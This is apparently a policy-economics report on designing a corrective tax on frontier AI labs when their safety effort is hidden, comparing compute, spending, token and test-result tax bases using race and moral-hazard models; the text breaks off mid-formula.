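# Taxing AI development when safety effort cannot be observed

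## Why hidden safety effort is a problem for a tax on AI risk

A corrective tax is a charge on an activity that harms people other than those who profit from it. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, the British economist who worked out the idea in the 1920s. Its main purpose is to change behaviour rather than to raise revenue.

Suppose a paint factory on a river makes a profit of 100 on its first tonne of paint each week, 80 on its second, 60 on its third, 40 on its fourth and 20 on its fifth. Each tonne also sends waste downstream that costs a fishery 50. Without a tax, the factory makes all five tonnes because each is profitable, even though the fourth and fifth cost the fishery more than they earn the factory. A tax of 50 per tonne makes those two unprofitable, so the factory stops after the third. To achieve this, the authority needs to know the damage per tonne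 and the number of tonnes produced, but it does not need to see the factory's books.

Now suppose the factory could fit a filter that removes most of the waste. A tax on waste gives it a reason to do so, because less waste means a smaller bill. A tax on paint gives it no such reason, so the factory will make less paint but won't install the filter. An authority that can measure the paint but not the waste in the river may therefore lose the cheapest way to reduce pollution.

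A tax on the risks of advanced AI has the same problem. The danger is that one of the most capable ("frontier") AI models fails catastrophically or that humans lose control of it. An authority can count the chips and read the accounts of the companies that develop these models, which this report calls labs. But it cannot measure safety effort, meaning everything a lab does that lowers the chance of catastrophe. Nobody levies such a tax today. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) includes catastrophic risk among the harms that AI firms shift onto others, but the American proposals it collects have other aims. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax in company stock to start a public wealth fund, Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to pay into a fund for workers and infrastructure, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax tied to data centres' electricity use.

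### What a racing lab leaves out of its sums

Labs hurry because being first is profitable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs, each choosing what share of its computing power ("compute") to spend on making its models more capable. A lab that spends a larger share will sooner build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and is more likely to win a commercial prize. It also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's stake, whichever lab caused it. The race externality is the cost that a lab's speed and thin safety work impose on others, and it has two parts.

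One part is the hazard externality, the added risk that falls on others and that the lab ignores. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of three labs 900, and one lab can speed up in a way that raises the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected loss is 9 for each lab and 27 in total, but the lab making the decision weighs only its own 9. If the extra speed is worth 15 to that lab, it goes ahead, and the industry is 12 worse off. People outside the industry would lose as well. Gan's calculation counts only the labs' own stakes, so a rate that served the public would have to add those outside losses.

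The other part is business stealing, the private gain from arriving first that is matched by a rival's loss. Some lab gets the prize whether all three hurry or all three take their time. In Gan's calibration, a lab with a year's lead over two level rivals wins with probability 55 percent instead of one third, and the rivals' combined chances fall by the same amount. The two parts also compound, because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private reason for speed three times the weight it would have if the lab counted all of it. Gan's racing labs get through the dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, while a single rule binding all three would extend it to 69 months. These figures are illustrative. Gan assumed some of the inputs, took others from a forecasting group's worked example, and measured none of them at a real lab.

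Economists disagree about how far the labs' own fear of catastrophe slows them down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a disaster harms every lab equally, so the harm cancels out when a lab compares moving now with letting a rival move, and a worse catastrophe deters nobody. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a milder result for two firms. Disaster ends both firms' profits, so each firm's caution also protects the other, and the firms can hold each other to a slower pace when risk rises steeply enough. They race without end when risk is low and they discount the future heavily. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a lab expects holding back to reduce the danger or expects a rival to run the same risk a month later. The case for a corrective tax holds either way, because only the lab that hurries pays the tax, so it does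 not cancel out as the shared harm does.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, splitting the industry into more firms moves resources toward speed. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

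### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Much of this work descends from a 2013 report, published in a journal in 2016. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws its capability by chance and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is capability minus safety, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and only its safety level affects the outcome for everyone. If that level is 0.7, the project has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of disaster.

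A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff depends on "enmity", a number between 0 and 1. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) interpret an enmity of 0.4 to mean that a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

When teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own, a team that slightly reduces its safety level becomes slightly more likely to win, but also slightly more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(e × n), capped at 1, where μ is the maximum capability, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. If μ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, which gives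 an 80% chance. If the enmity between two teams is halved, they choose complete safety.

Openness about capability raises the risk here. When all teams know each other's strength, the leader goes only fast enough to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it takes less care when its lead is small. For the two hostile teams above, the average chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. A tax authority that publishes what it learns about each lab's progress could increase the risk in the same way.

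The model doesn't include a tax, but it shows the problem a tax authority would face. Suppose the authority can see only the teams' scores. A strong team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3, and so does a weak team with capability 0.4 and safety 0.1. The authority would tax both teams the same amount, although the strong team's AI carries a 40 percent chance of disaster and the weak team's a 90 percent chance.

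### Hidden action and hidden type

The example of those two teams combines two things an authority may not know. One is the lab's characteristics, such as how capable it is, how well staffed it is, and how hard it finds safety work. Economists call such a characteristic a hidden type. The other is what the lab does. When one party's costly action cannot be observed by those it affects, economists call the problem moral hazard, a term from insurance. For example, a driver with full cover has less reason to lock the car, and the insurer is not there to check. The driver's bad eyesight would be part of their type.

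Hidden traits and hidden actions need different remedies. An insurer can test a driver's eyesight once and rely on the result for years, but no single test will show whether the driver locked the car last night. Similarly, an authority could learn everything about a lab's talent, chips and models and still not know later that week whether the safety team had received the machines assigned to it.

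*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. The regulator knows each lab's type perfectly and can set each lab its own price for compute. Even then, moral hazard remains, because a lab that buys cheap compute for safety can use it for performance instead. To solve the problem, the regulator would also need to know how labs use their compute.

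### The example lab and the two prices

The rest of the argument uses an example lab from Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Of every 100 units of the lab's compute, 50 are capability compute, which makes models more capable; 5 are safety compute, which makes models less dangerous with little gain in capability; and 45 are customer compute, which runs models for paying users. This 50/5/45 compute split is an assumption and doesn't describe any actual company. For example, paying customers' share is lower in the few figures Anthropic has disclosed.

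If the authority could observe everything, it would set two prices. Capability work adds to the risk that others bear, so each unit should carry a charge equal to the harm it does them:

charge = (loss to others in a catastrophe) × (rise in its probability per extra unit of capability compute) + (prize money taken from rivals)

Safety work lowers the risk that others bear, and deserves a payment for the same reason:

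payment = (loss to others in a catastrophe) × (fall in its probability per extra unit of safety work)

This pair is the first-best tax, which falls directly on the harm, as if nothing were hidden. In an invented example, the loss to others is 1,000. An extra unit of capability compute raises the risk by 0.2 percentage points, which adds 2 to the expected loss, and takes 1 from rivals, so the charge is 3. An extra unit of safety compute lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, so the payment is 5. The table compares the example lab's bill under this pair with its bill under two simpler taxes.

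| What the lab does (capability/safety/customers) | Tax of 1.25 on all compute | Charge of 3 on capability only | Charge of 3 and payment of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 50/5/45 | 125 | 150 | 125 |
| Moves 5 units from capability to customers: 45/5/50 | 125 | 135 | 110 |
| Moves 5 units from capability to safety: 45/10/45 | 125 | 135 | 85 |
| Moves 5 units from customers to safety: 50/10/40 | 125 | 150 | 100 |
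| Stays at 50/5/45 but reports 45/10/45 | 125 | 135 | 85 |

The tax on all compute gives the lab a reason to use less compute, but not to change how it divides compute among uses. The charge on capability slows the lab down, but it is the same for a unit that goes to customers as for one that goes to safety. Under the pair of prices, moving five units from capability to safety saves the lab 40, equal to the move's benefit to everyone else.

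In the last row, the lab changes only its report. It saves the same 40, but the risk does not fall. This is relabelling, which means reporting capability work as safety work to pay less tax. The payment makes relabelling much more tempting, because under the charge alone the false report is worth only 15. A payment for safety work is effective only if the authority can tell real safety work from an imitation, which it cannot do under moral hazard.

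If the authority dropped the payment and relied on the charge alone, it would still slow the race, which is worth something. But a charge on all compute can backfire, because labs would cut spending on safety as well as on speed. Jensen and colleagues modelled two identical labs whose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute used for them. More expensive compute made the outcome safer only where a one percent gain in performance reduced safety by more than one percent.

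Dropping the charge and keeping the payment could lead labs to race harder. In his paper on the race, Gan imposed an increase in the safety share of all three labs from 5 to 25 percent. The labs responded by raising the share of their compute in capability work from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe fell only from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, it was 4.1 percent. The rebound is probably too strong, because Gan's labs can take compute from customers without counting the lost sales, which real labs would count. Its direction is still believable, because labs have less to fear from speed when development is safer.

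The literature offers one way around the visibility problem, a drastic one, which is to subsidise a single lab's compute. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy makes the chance of disaster arbitrarily low without anyone monitoring the lab. Its rivals can no longer compete, so the lab has compute to spare for safety and a reason to avoid disaster. But a smaller subsidy can increase the risk, and a large enough one would require a government to choose a monopolist in such a consequential technology.

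Another reason to pair the prices is that the charges can cover the payments to labs. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares audits and fines, which raise safety spending without public money but may slow the adoption of AI, with subsidies, which raise both safety spending and profits but need funding. At the pair's starting split, the example lab owes 150 in charges and receives 25.

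### Safety effort that uses no chips

So far this report has used safety compute as a stand-in for safety effort, which makes the authority's task look easier than it is. Much of what makes a lab careful draws little power and leaves no trace in its chip use. A senior researcher may spend a month trying to break a model before release. A manager may delay a launch because a test result looks odd, or refuse to let a model work on the company's own code.

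In Gan's allocation model, half of a lab's safety learning at the reference split needs no dedicated compute and comes, for example, from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute, so doubling the example lab's safety compute from 5 units to 10 speeds up its safety learning by about a fifth. The one-half is an assumption, and the true figure could be well above or below it. If it is roughly right, an authority that verified every safety chip perfectly would pay for only about half of the safety learning at the example lab's starting split, and might distort the rest. A lab paid per unit of safety compute has a reason to run large, dull experiments and to move its best people off safety work that earns nothing.

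Even when developers report honestly, the boundary between safety and capability research is blurred. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can also advance capability. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so two fair-minded auditors could classify it differently.

### The order of the design job

An authority in this position has to tax a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for the unobservable one that causes the harm. The best tax on a proxy is called a second-best tax, and its rate follows a different formula from the pair of prices above. Faivre and Cen break the design of an AI tax into the choice of objective, tax base, taxpayer, instrument and rate, and require the base to be measurable. Here the objective is lower catastrophe risk and the taxpayer is the lab, so the harder choices of base, instrument and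 rate remain.

The authority has to choose what to tax before it sets the rate, because the right rate depends on how closely the taxed proxy follows the harm and on how labs change the untaxed parts of their business once the proxy costs more. Given a base and a rate, one can estimate how much of the race externality the tax corrects, and whether a safety credit, a reduction in tax for safety work that the authority accepts as proven, would correct more. The authority then has to decide how to check what labs report. If the checks turn out to be weak, it has to choose a base that is harder to fake, even if that base follows the harm less closely.

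## Choosing what to tax

A tax base for AI development can make speed more expensive, and it can give careful labs a smaller tax bill than careless ones. These two effects match the two prices the authority would set if it could observe everything. Almost any measure of a lab's size achieves the first to some degree. Few bases achieve the second, and labs can easily misreport those that do.

### The informativeness principle

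The Finnish economist Bengt Holmström worked out which measures can do the second job in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). In his model, an employer pays a worker whose effort nobody else can see. The employer sees the worker's output, x, and could also look at a further signal, y, such as a customer survey. Holmström proved that using y can leave both sides better off only if y adds information about effort that x does not already give. This is the informativeness principle. In symbols, with a for effort, the employer can ignore y if the probability of seeing x and y together splits into two factors:

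f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

Effort then appears only in the factor that does not contain y, so once the employer knows x, learning y does not change the odds that the worker tried hard.

Suppose an authority hires a team to attack each lab's safeguards. Careful labs hold out 60 percent of the time and careless labs 30 percent, so holding out is evidence of care and the tax should depend on the result. Suppose the authority also knows how skilled the attackers were. Against experts, careful labs hold out 40 percent of the time and careless labs 5 percent. Against novices, the figures are 80 and 55 percent. Holding out against experts is therefore much stronger evidence of care than holding out against novices, so the tax should also depend on the attackers' skill, even though the lab doesn't control it.

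Unlike the worker in Holmström's model, a lab can often fake the signal. If careless labs study the attackers' methods and learn to resist attacks as often as careful ones, the result no longer distinguishes them, so a measure can satisfy the principle when an authority adopts it and fail a year later. The principle also applies only to evidence about care. A chip count that fails it may still be a reasonable basis for a charge on speed, because compute used to build capabilities adds to the risk whether or not it is evidence of the lab's care.

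The table applies a simple version of the test to seven candidate bases, roughly in order of how easily an outsider can observe them. In the example, a lab moves 5 of its 100 units of compute from capability to safety.

| Tax base | Who holds a record besides the lab | Effect of the move on the lab's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Chip sellers, customs offices, power companies | None |
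| Total compute | Cloud providers, for rented machines | None |
| Training compute per model | Cloud providers, in part | Lower only if the 5 units come out of a taxed training run |
| R&D spending | Financial auditors, tax offices | None |
| Tokens or revenue | Customers, cloud resellers | None |
| Compute split | Nobody, unless auditors have access | Lower |
| Published test results | The public | Lower only if the extra work improves the results |

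### Chips, data centres and total compute

Chips are the easiest thing to count because a handful of firms sell most of the advanced ones and a large data centre is hard to hide from its electricity supplier. But a lab can reduce its tax bill by putting chips in a partner's name, building data centres abroad or renting. Renting is already common, which is why Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute each developer uses separately from what it owns.

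A tax on all AI chips would also reach many companies that are not in the race. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at around 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably account for less than half. Their share may grow a lot within a few years, but for now most of the tax revenue would come from firms whose chips add little to the race.

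A tax on each lab's total compute is better targeted. Cloud providers' invoices show the hours a lab rents, while the lab's own logs are the main record for machines it owns. The unit of measurement is a weak point. Engineers usually measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), but *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that a FLOP means different things on different chips. For example, a chip from FuriosaAI performs a more complex basic operation than an ordinary graphics chip, so each counted operation does more work. A tax per operation would give labs a reason to buy such chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose converting every chip-hour into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, and having labs publish the conversion ratios.

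On its own, total compute fails Holmström's test, because a careful lab and a careless one can both use 100 units. But like the attackers' skill, it helps the authority interpret another signal, in this case a report of the compute split. If invoices show a total of 100 units and customers' bills account for 45, the lab cannot claim 60 units of safety work. Any scheme that uses the split should therefore also use the total.

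### Training compute per model

Governments have already used training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Hooker (2024) concluded that these thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

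Algorithmic progress is one reason a tax on compute would weaken over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace held for two years, a lab could reach the same performance with an eighth of the compute and, at a fixed rate, pay an eighth of the tax. An authority would have to keep raising the rate to charge the same amount for the same capability.

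Labs can also build on models that they or others have already trained, or train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Labs with little compute have the most reason to do this. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that labs this far behind can try to use their compute more efficiently. The authority would tax the original training run but might charge almost nothing for a model derived from it.

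The third gap is the compute that labs use after the main training run. In reasoning training, a model learns to work through hard problems at length, and afterwards it can use more compute on each answer. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that such techniques turn compute into capability at different rates, and that an extra unit of compute probably adds more capability in reasoning training than in the main run. A tax on the main run alone would push labs towards reasoning training.

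The authority could close part of this gap by taxing all the compute a lab uses for research, including small experiments that never become a product. Some evidence suggests that this compute drives the pace of development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that its models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below half after allowing for the research compute a company would add as its researchers became more productive.

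Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. Under this model, a lab that halved its research compute and kept the same labour would progress about 27 percent more slowly. The slowdown would be larger if AI agents did much of the labour, since they need chips too. The exponents are assumptions, but the formula shows why a tax on research compute can slow a lab even when its best ideas come from people.

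Training compute still does not show how much care a lab takes. A lab that tests a model for six months before release can report the same training compute as one that releases its model the day after training ends.

### Research spending, tokens and revenue

One advantage of taxing R&D spending is that accountants already record it. Auditors check the accounts of listed companies, which have included Anthropic since 19 November 2026. The total is therefore hard to fake, but managers have some freedom to decide which costs count as research and which as running the service. Epoch AI tried to divide the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into R&D compute, other compute, staff and other costs, but could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs.

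The larger problem with taxing R&D spending is that the tax falls on safety researchers' salaries. Much of a lab's safety effort uses few chips, so a compute tax adds little to its cost, while a tax on R&D spending makes it more expensive. The authority would learn more from a breakdown of staff by team, because a careful lab is likely to employ more people to find faults in its models. But a lab can quickly change job titles to make its safety team look larger.

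A government could also tax tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Customers and cloud resellers hold copies of the bills, so a lab would struggle to hide its sales. It could still redesign its tokens so that each held more text, to reduce its tax. A tax on revenue would avoid that problem, but OpenAI and Anthropic account differently for sales made through cloud companies.

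A token tax is a poor way to charge for speed because it makes customer compute more expensive and leaves capability compute untaxed. If the example lab paid 1 per unit of customer compute, its bill would be 45. Moving five units from customers to capability would cut the bill to 40 and raise the risk. A revenue tax has the same effect, but it also reduces the commercial prize that labs race for, so they should race a little less hard. A profit tax would raise nothing from some of the labs that matter most. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026).

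### The compute split

The compute split is the only tax base in the table that directly rewards a lab for moving compute from capability to safety. It is also the one an authority has the least evidence about, because only the lab knows what each job on its machines was for.

Dean and Larsen describe how a lab could track its use of compute. It would log every job's chip-hours, the person or account that started it, the model, and the code and data. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work, and the lab would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects. In their invented example, capability work takes 66 percent of compute, including 2 points of customer use that feeds back into training. Other customer use takes 19 percent, misuse classifiers take 4 percent, other research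 takes 4 percent, and 7 percent sits idle.

A lab could cheat when sorting its work without telling an outright lie. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also helps safety. Similarly, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather misclassify harmless work as capability work than miss capability work. They point out that the simplest robust rule would be to count everything a lab does as capability work. That would remove the incentive to mislabel jobs, but also any reward for safety.

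A broad definition suits a charge on capability better than a payment for safety. Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error matters little for a charge on two thirds of a lab's compute, but it exceeds the 4 percent that goes to non-capability research in their example. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tries to avoid the classification problem. It would require a minimum amount of safety compute and make labs publish nearly all the code and results from it, so a lab that used this compute for capability research would help its rivals.

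In a cruder version of the split, the authority only has to distinguish customer compute from all other compute. The example lab would pay tax on 55 units, the total of its capability and safety compute. The authority could check the lab's records against customers' bills, and a lab would gain nothing by relabeling a capability experiment as a safety one. It could still run internal work through a friendly customer's account. The tax also doesn't depend on how much care a lab takes, so any reward for safety would need a separate credit.

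### What labs disclose about safety compute

Anthropic has come closest to publishing a compute split. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three regular public measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, so the figure is conservative.

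Press accounts differ on what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. Mint, The Indian Express and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* report it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that 6 to 12 percent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. Her range fits the first reading, which is probably right.

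A tax authority should be careful with the 6 percent figure too. It is a share of research compute, which excludes the compute that serves customers. If the example lab matched it, safety would take 3.3 of its 55 research units instead of 5. The figure also covers a single week that the company chose. If a tax depended on such a sample, a lab could schedule its large safety experiments for the sampled days, so the authority would need figures for the whole year.

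Percentages are also a worse tax base than units of compute. Suppose the example lab moves 25 units of compute from capability research to serving customers and leaves its 5 safety units alone. Safety's share of research compute rises from 9 percent to 17 percent, although the lab does no more safety work than before. The lab is less dangerous because it is slower, and a charge per unit of capability compute already rewards it for that. If the authority also paid for the higher share, it would reward the same change twice.

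Even an accurate figure for safety compute is only partial evidence of how careful a lab is. According to Business Today, Anthropic says compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety because some safety research depends more on human expertise. Safety compute still passes Holmström's test if careful labs tend to use more of it, but a low figure alone does not show that a lab is careless.

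An authority could not tax or reward a lab's promise to spend a percentage of its compute on safety without knowing what the percentage refers to, over what period, and who does the counting. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. If a lab's compute then grew tenfold, a pledge like this would amount to only 2 percent of the new total. In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had resigned that month and said that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. More recently, OpenAI's research chief has spoken of moving 5 to 10 percent of compute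 to safety.

On 30 November 2026, the heads of both companies described safety effort in other terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in an essay that the company would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while continuing smaller-scale research. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) identifies the essay as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety, security and compliance teams, and that more than 100 other employees were following.

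Few of the tax bases in the table would reflect the delay or the reassignment of staff. A tax on training compute would collect the same amount six weeks later, and a tax on R&D spending would treat the engineers' salaries the same before and after the move. Yet the delay and the reassignment of a hundred staff may reduce risk more than raising safety's share of compute by a percentage point would.

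In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They gave no figure for safety compute. They proposed that labs demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, and suggested perplexity as part of a shared measure of capability. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, with lower scores being better.

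### Published test results

Under a compute tax, a lab could lower its bill by finding a way to train an equally capable model with less compute. A tax on measured capability would solve this problem. But if capability is measured by perplexity, the result depends on the text that testers choose, and a lab that obtains the text in advance can train on it. Perplexity is also evidence of how capable a model is, not of how carefully the lab built it.

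Safety tests measure the hidden action more closely. A lab that works hard on safeguards should do better when outsiders try to break them, so the results meet Holmström's criterion, provided that the lab does not control which results appear. A lab that runs its own tests can choose easy ones, repeat them until the model passes, or publish only the good scores. Careful labs may publish worse results because they look harder for faults. Independent testers who set the tests and publish every score would remove some of these problems, but the authority would still need to know how difficult the tests were.

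Many models have no published safety results to assess. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reported that only 31 (3.6 percent) had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The companies may have run tests privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American developers, though the leading American labs have published safety reports for some major models.

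A tax on published test results would also have to cover unpublished ones, because otherwise a lab with a bad score would keep it private. If the authority treated every missing result as a failure, labs would publish more, but small developers with harmless models would pay for tests they do not need. Applying that rule only to labs above a certain level of total compute would exempt most of these developers.

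### What the 2026 proposals would tax

Legislators have shown little interest in most of these bases. Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group, lists 34 ways to tax AI that American governments have proposed or could adopt. Ten apply to data centres, through taxes on things such as their property, electricity, water or emissions. Two apply to chips and other computer equipment, three to data, and ten to AI companies and their products, including taxes on revenue and tokens. The other nine are taxes on automation and general tax reforms. None is based on training compute, the compute split or test results.

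Ramzanali writes that taxes can raise revenue, make data centres pay for the costs they impose on communities, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check the power of large companies. The choice of tax bases fits these aims. Taxing electricity and water makes sense for a town worried about its grid or reservoir, but it is a poor way to address catastrophe risk, because a data centre that serves customers may use as much power as one that trains the next frontier model.

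Existing tax breaks also work against a tax on chips. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and that the breaks behind the AI boom include faster deductions for equipment. A chip tax would have to exceed whatever part of that subsidy reaches AI chips before it made them more expensive than in an untaxed market.

Two of the taxes on the list could still be a starting point for a tax on race risk. A cloud computing tax would cover the machines that labs rent, and a computer equipment tax would cover the ones they own. If an authority applied both taxes only to frontier labs and exempted the compute used to serve customers, the result would be close to the cruder version of the compute split.

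## Setting a compute tax when safety effort is hidden

A tax on frontier labs that exempts customer compute would fall on the example lab's 55 units of R&D compute, 50 used for capability and 5 for safety. The authority cannot tell the two apart, so it has to tax both at the same rate.

### One rate for two uses

A lab adds compute to a use until the last unit earns only as much as it costs. If the authority then taxes every unit, the lab gives up the units that earn less than their cost plus the tax. The last units it gives up each have a net value to the lab about equal to the tax, whether it was using them for capability or safety.

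Suppose the tax stands at 1, and a small increase would make the lab give up ten more units, nine of capability compute and one of safety compute. The lab loses about 10. A capability unit does harm of 3 to others, as in the earlier example, so giving up nine spares them 27. Let a safety unit now prevent harm of 8, instead of the earlier 5, so that giving one up costs others 8. They gain 19 overall, which is more than the lab loses, so the increase is worthwhile. The authority should keep raising the rate until the ten units are worth 19 to the lab as well:

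best rate = (3 × 9 − 8 × 1) / 10 = 1.9

The best tax rate equals the average external harm per unit of compute that the lab gives up, counting compute used for safety as negative harm. The tax payments do not affect this rate because the public receives whatever the lab pays.

Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, found that when users of a congested facility such as a road cause different amounts of harm but pay the same price, the best surcharge is an average of the harms, weighted by how much each user's demand falls when the price rises. An MIT teaching note, Struyven (2012), *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, explains the weights with cars. A toll that mainly takes low-polluting cars off the road does less good, so it should be lower.

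A compute tax likewise does less good when safety work makes up more of what it cuts. If the ten units consist of seven capability units and three safety units, the best rate is (21 − 24) / 10 = −0.3, which is a small subsidy on R&D compute. In general, the best rate is 3 minus 11 times safety's share of the cut, so it reaches zero when that share is 3/11, or about 27 percent.

| Safety's share of the cut | Safety unit prevents harm of 8 | Safety unit prevents harm of 5 | Prevents 8, ignoring business stealing |
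|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 30% | −0.3 | 0.6 | −1.0 |

The last column leaves out business stealing, the harm a lab does by taking prize money from its rivals. Each capability unit harms others by 3, of which 2 is added risk and 1 is business stealing. Business stealing belongs in the formula even though a tax on all labs may leave each lab's chance of winning unchanged. When a lab gives up a unit worth 1.9 to it, its rivals keep 1 of that, so the industry loses only 0.9. Ignoring business stealing would cut the best rate in the main example from 1.9 to 1.0.

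### How much of the cut would fall on safety?

Safety compute is only 5 of the example lab's 55 taxed units. If the lab cut safety and capability compute by the same percentage, 9 percent of the total cut would come from safety compute and the best tax rate would be 2.0. For 27 percent to come from safety compute, the lab would have to cut it by a percentage 3.75 times as large as the percentage cut in capability compute.

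That gap is large but conceivable. Safety compute brings in little revenue, so it may be the first thing a manager cuts when chips become more expensive. OpenAI's reported refusals of chips to its safety team are consistent with this, but a chip shortage inside one company is weak evidence of how labs would respond to a tax. A lab could instead protect its safety budget because the budget is small, or because regulators and staff are watching it. Nobody outside the labs has the data to estimate the two responses, and an authority would probably learn them only after imposing the tax.

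How labs respond to the tax also depends on its rate. A lab might first cut wasteful training experiments, and cut safety work only when the tax is high. The weights in the formula have to reflect the cuts a lab makes near the best rate, so an authority that measured them at a very low rate could set the final rate too high.

Diamond also showed that the rule can fail when one person's demand depends on another's. In a two-driver example that Struyven works through, one driver responds to the price and the other mostly to traffic. Without a surcharge, they drive 0.25 and 0.075 units. If the price rises by 10 percent, the first cuts back to 0.21 and the second, who likes an emptier road, increases to 0.087. The best surcharge is zero even though each driver harms the other. Labs could interact similarly if a tax slowed one of them and a rival sped up because it saw a better chance of winning.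 The authority would then need to know how the whole industry responds to the tax, including how labs react to each other.

The authority might also reduce the harm by taxing or subsidising related goods. In *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities*, Green and Sheshinski (1976) show that the best policy sometimes targets only goods that people use together with, or in place of, the harmful one, even when the authority could tax the harmful good directly. For labs, the authority could subsidise something that safety work uses heavily and capability work uses little, such as outside teams who attack a model's safeguards. That would offset some of the damage that the tax does to safety, without requiring anyone to sort the lab's compute jobs into safety and capability work.

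### The Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model

The formula above takes the lab's cuts as given. Jensen and colleagues instead let labs choose how to respond to a price, with the race and the disaster both in view. In their notation, Xp is the compute a lab uses for performance, Xs is the compute it uses for safety, and the two are produced as follows:

performance: p = B × Xp^β

safety: s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

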